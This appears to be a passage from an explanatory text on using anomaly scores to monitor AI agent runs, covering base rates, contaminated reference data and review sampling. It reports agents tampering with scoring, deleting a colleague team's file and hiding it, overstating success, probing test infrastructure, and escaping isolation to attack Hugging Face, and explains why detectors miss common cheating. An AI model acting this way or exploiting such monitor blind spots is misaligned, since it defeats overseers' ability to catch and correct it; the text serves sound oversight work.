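A detector that ranked runs perfectly by how unusual they are would still raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10 million runs were harmful and the detector flagged the rarest 1%, it would flag 100,000 runs, at least 99.9% of them harmless. These might include an annual audit, the transfer of a 20-year-old database and a request in a language that few users speak. An anomaly score based on low probability density, like those some image detectors use, would correctly rank these runs as unusual.

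Harmful behavior can also be common. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its tests. One test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

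Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

Gray Swan designed the scenarios, so these rates don't measure how often the models cheat in everyday use. The estimates are also imprecise, because the company ran each variant of a scenario only five times. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%. Models with similar scores may be ranked in the wrong order, but sampling error cannot explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

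A baseline estimated from runs like Gemini 3.8 Flash's would treat cheating as normal. If each honest run has a value of 0 and each run with cheating a value of 1, the mean is 0.628. An honest run is then 0.628 from the mean and a cheating run 0.372, so the honest run has the higher anomaly score. Allowing for several modes would not solve this, because cheating would be one of them. A moving baseline could also come to treat cheating as normal if the company replaced an honest model with one that often cheated.

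### Cheating in the reference data

Smaller amounts of cheating in the reference data can also cause a detector to miss most cheating. Suppose an anomaly score ranks every run with cheating above every honest run, which is the best any score could do. An engineer who doesn't know that the reference data contain cheating sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of reference runs. The table shows what happens to new runs if the agents keep behaving the same way.

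| Share of reference runs with cheating | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 2% | 0% | 50% |
| 8% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 62.8% | 0% | 1.6% |

The detector in the last row would look perfect to anyone who checked only for false alarms, as would the pooled chart for the machine with two settings.

Removing the flagged runs and recalculating the threshold, as the chip-making engineer did with the coating samples, could eventually clean such data. But with a real score, some honest runs score higher than some cheating runs, and someone has to decide which flagged runs to remove and when to stop.

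Success can be a poor guide to normal behavior, but people who collect reference data often keep the successful runs and assume they are normal. Song and colleagues, for example, selected Skynet's normal runs by their success or high scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and auditors examined each of the 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating.

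Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found much less cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of its logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Different models and test conditions may explain part of the difference. An engineer who relied on the earlier figures might expect successful runs to be almost free of cheating and end up with reference data in which more than a third of the runs involved it.

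Kouremetis also tested strict instructions that listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers toward probing the test's infrastructure. Changing the instructions can therefore change the kind of misconduct as well as the amount, and reference data collected before the change may contain few examples of the new kind.

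Yao and colleagues found a similar problem in logs that contained no attacks. They ran their program on 100 such logs, with 394 steps it could check, to measure how often it wrongly flagged legitimate behavior. It flagged 38 steps. The researchers reviewed these by hand and found that in 25 of them the agent really had departed from the user's request.

The other 13 flagged steps were false alarms. Excluding the 25 real departures leaves 369 legitimate steps, so the false-alarm rate was 13/369, or 3.5%. If Yao and colleagues had assumed all the logs were clean, they would have counted the 25 correct detections as errors and calculated a rate of 38/394, or 9.6%. The program had flagged all 25 of these departures, so the logs may also have contained others that it missed.

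A false-alarm rate of 3.5% per step is high for routine monitoring. The logs had about four checkable steps each, so if errors are independent, about 13% of harmless logs would have at least one false alarm. Judging conduct against a request avoids treating common misconduct as normal, but it can still raise too many alarms. Yao and colleagues reduce the number of alarms by blaming an attack only if the program can trace a chain of unauthorized steps back to outside material, such as a web page.

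### Choosing runs for review

An anomaly score that is too imprecise to stop runs automatically can still help people decide which ones to read. Suppose the company can review 1,000 of its 10 million runs. If it chooses them at random, it has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 100 harmful runs. If it reviews the 1,000 with the highest scores, using the detector with an AUROC of 0.995 from the earlier example, it finds about 45. More than 95% of the reviewed runs are still harmless, but at five minutes per run, one or two people working full-time can read all 1,000 in about two weeks.

 

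The score can also reveal misconduct that nobody has written a rule against. The persistent model's failures were new to OpenAI's tests, and a detector trained on earlier models' runs might have given high scores to its repeated attempts to get past restrictions. But its legitimate work was also unusually persistent, so many harmless runs would probably have scored high too.

Counting alarms can reveal an incident even when each alarm is weak evidence. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages. If 10 million runs are spread over five months, a detector with a 0.89% false-alarm rate raises about 590 false alarms a day. The upper three-sigma limit for the daily count would be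 about 670, assuming Poisson variation. If 1,200 harmful runs occurred on one day, they would add nearly 1,070 alarms and raise the count far above that limit. But a hundred harmful runs spread over five months would add less than one alarm a day, too few to detect this way.

An investigation can also start from a suspicious step. Yao and colleagues mixed records of attacks, each with about three malicious tool calls, into logs with 9,000 harmless ones. Their program started from one anomalous call, worked backwards through the unauthorized steps, and in 94% of 600 attacks found where the malicious instruction had entered. The researchers chose the starting call themselves, so the result doesn't measure how well the program would work on calls flagged by an anomaly detector, most of which would be false alarms.

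Reviewing only the highest-scoring runs cannot show how many harmful runs score low. A random sample could, but it would have to be very large if the harm is rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts for two kinds of misconduct, one of which was overstating success. A sample of that size can measure common misconduct, but it would have only about an 8% chance of including at least one case of misconduct that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

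The company can instead plant harmful runs and count how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 89 of 100, its recall for runs of that kind is probably between 81% and 94%. The estimate applies only to the kinds of harm the testers thought of. The company also has to keep the planted runs out of the reference data.
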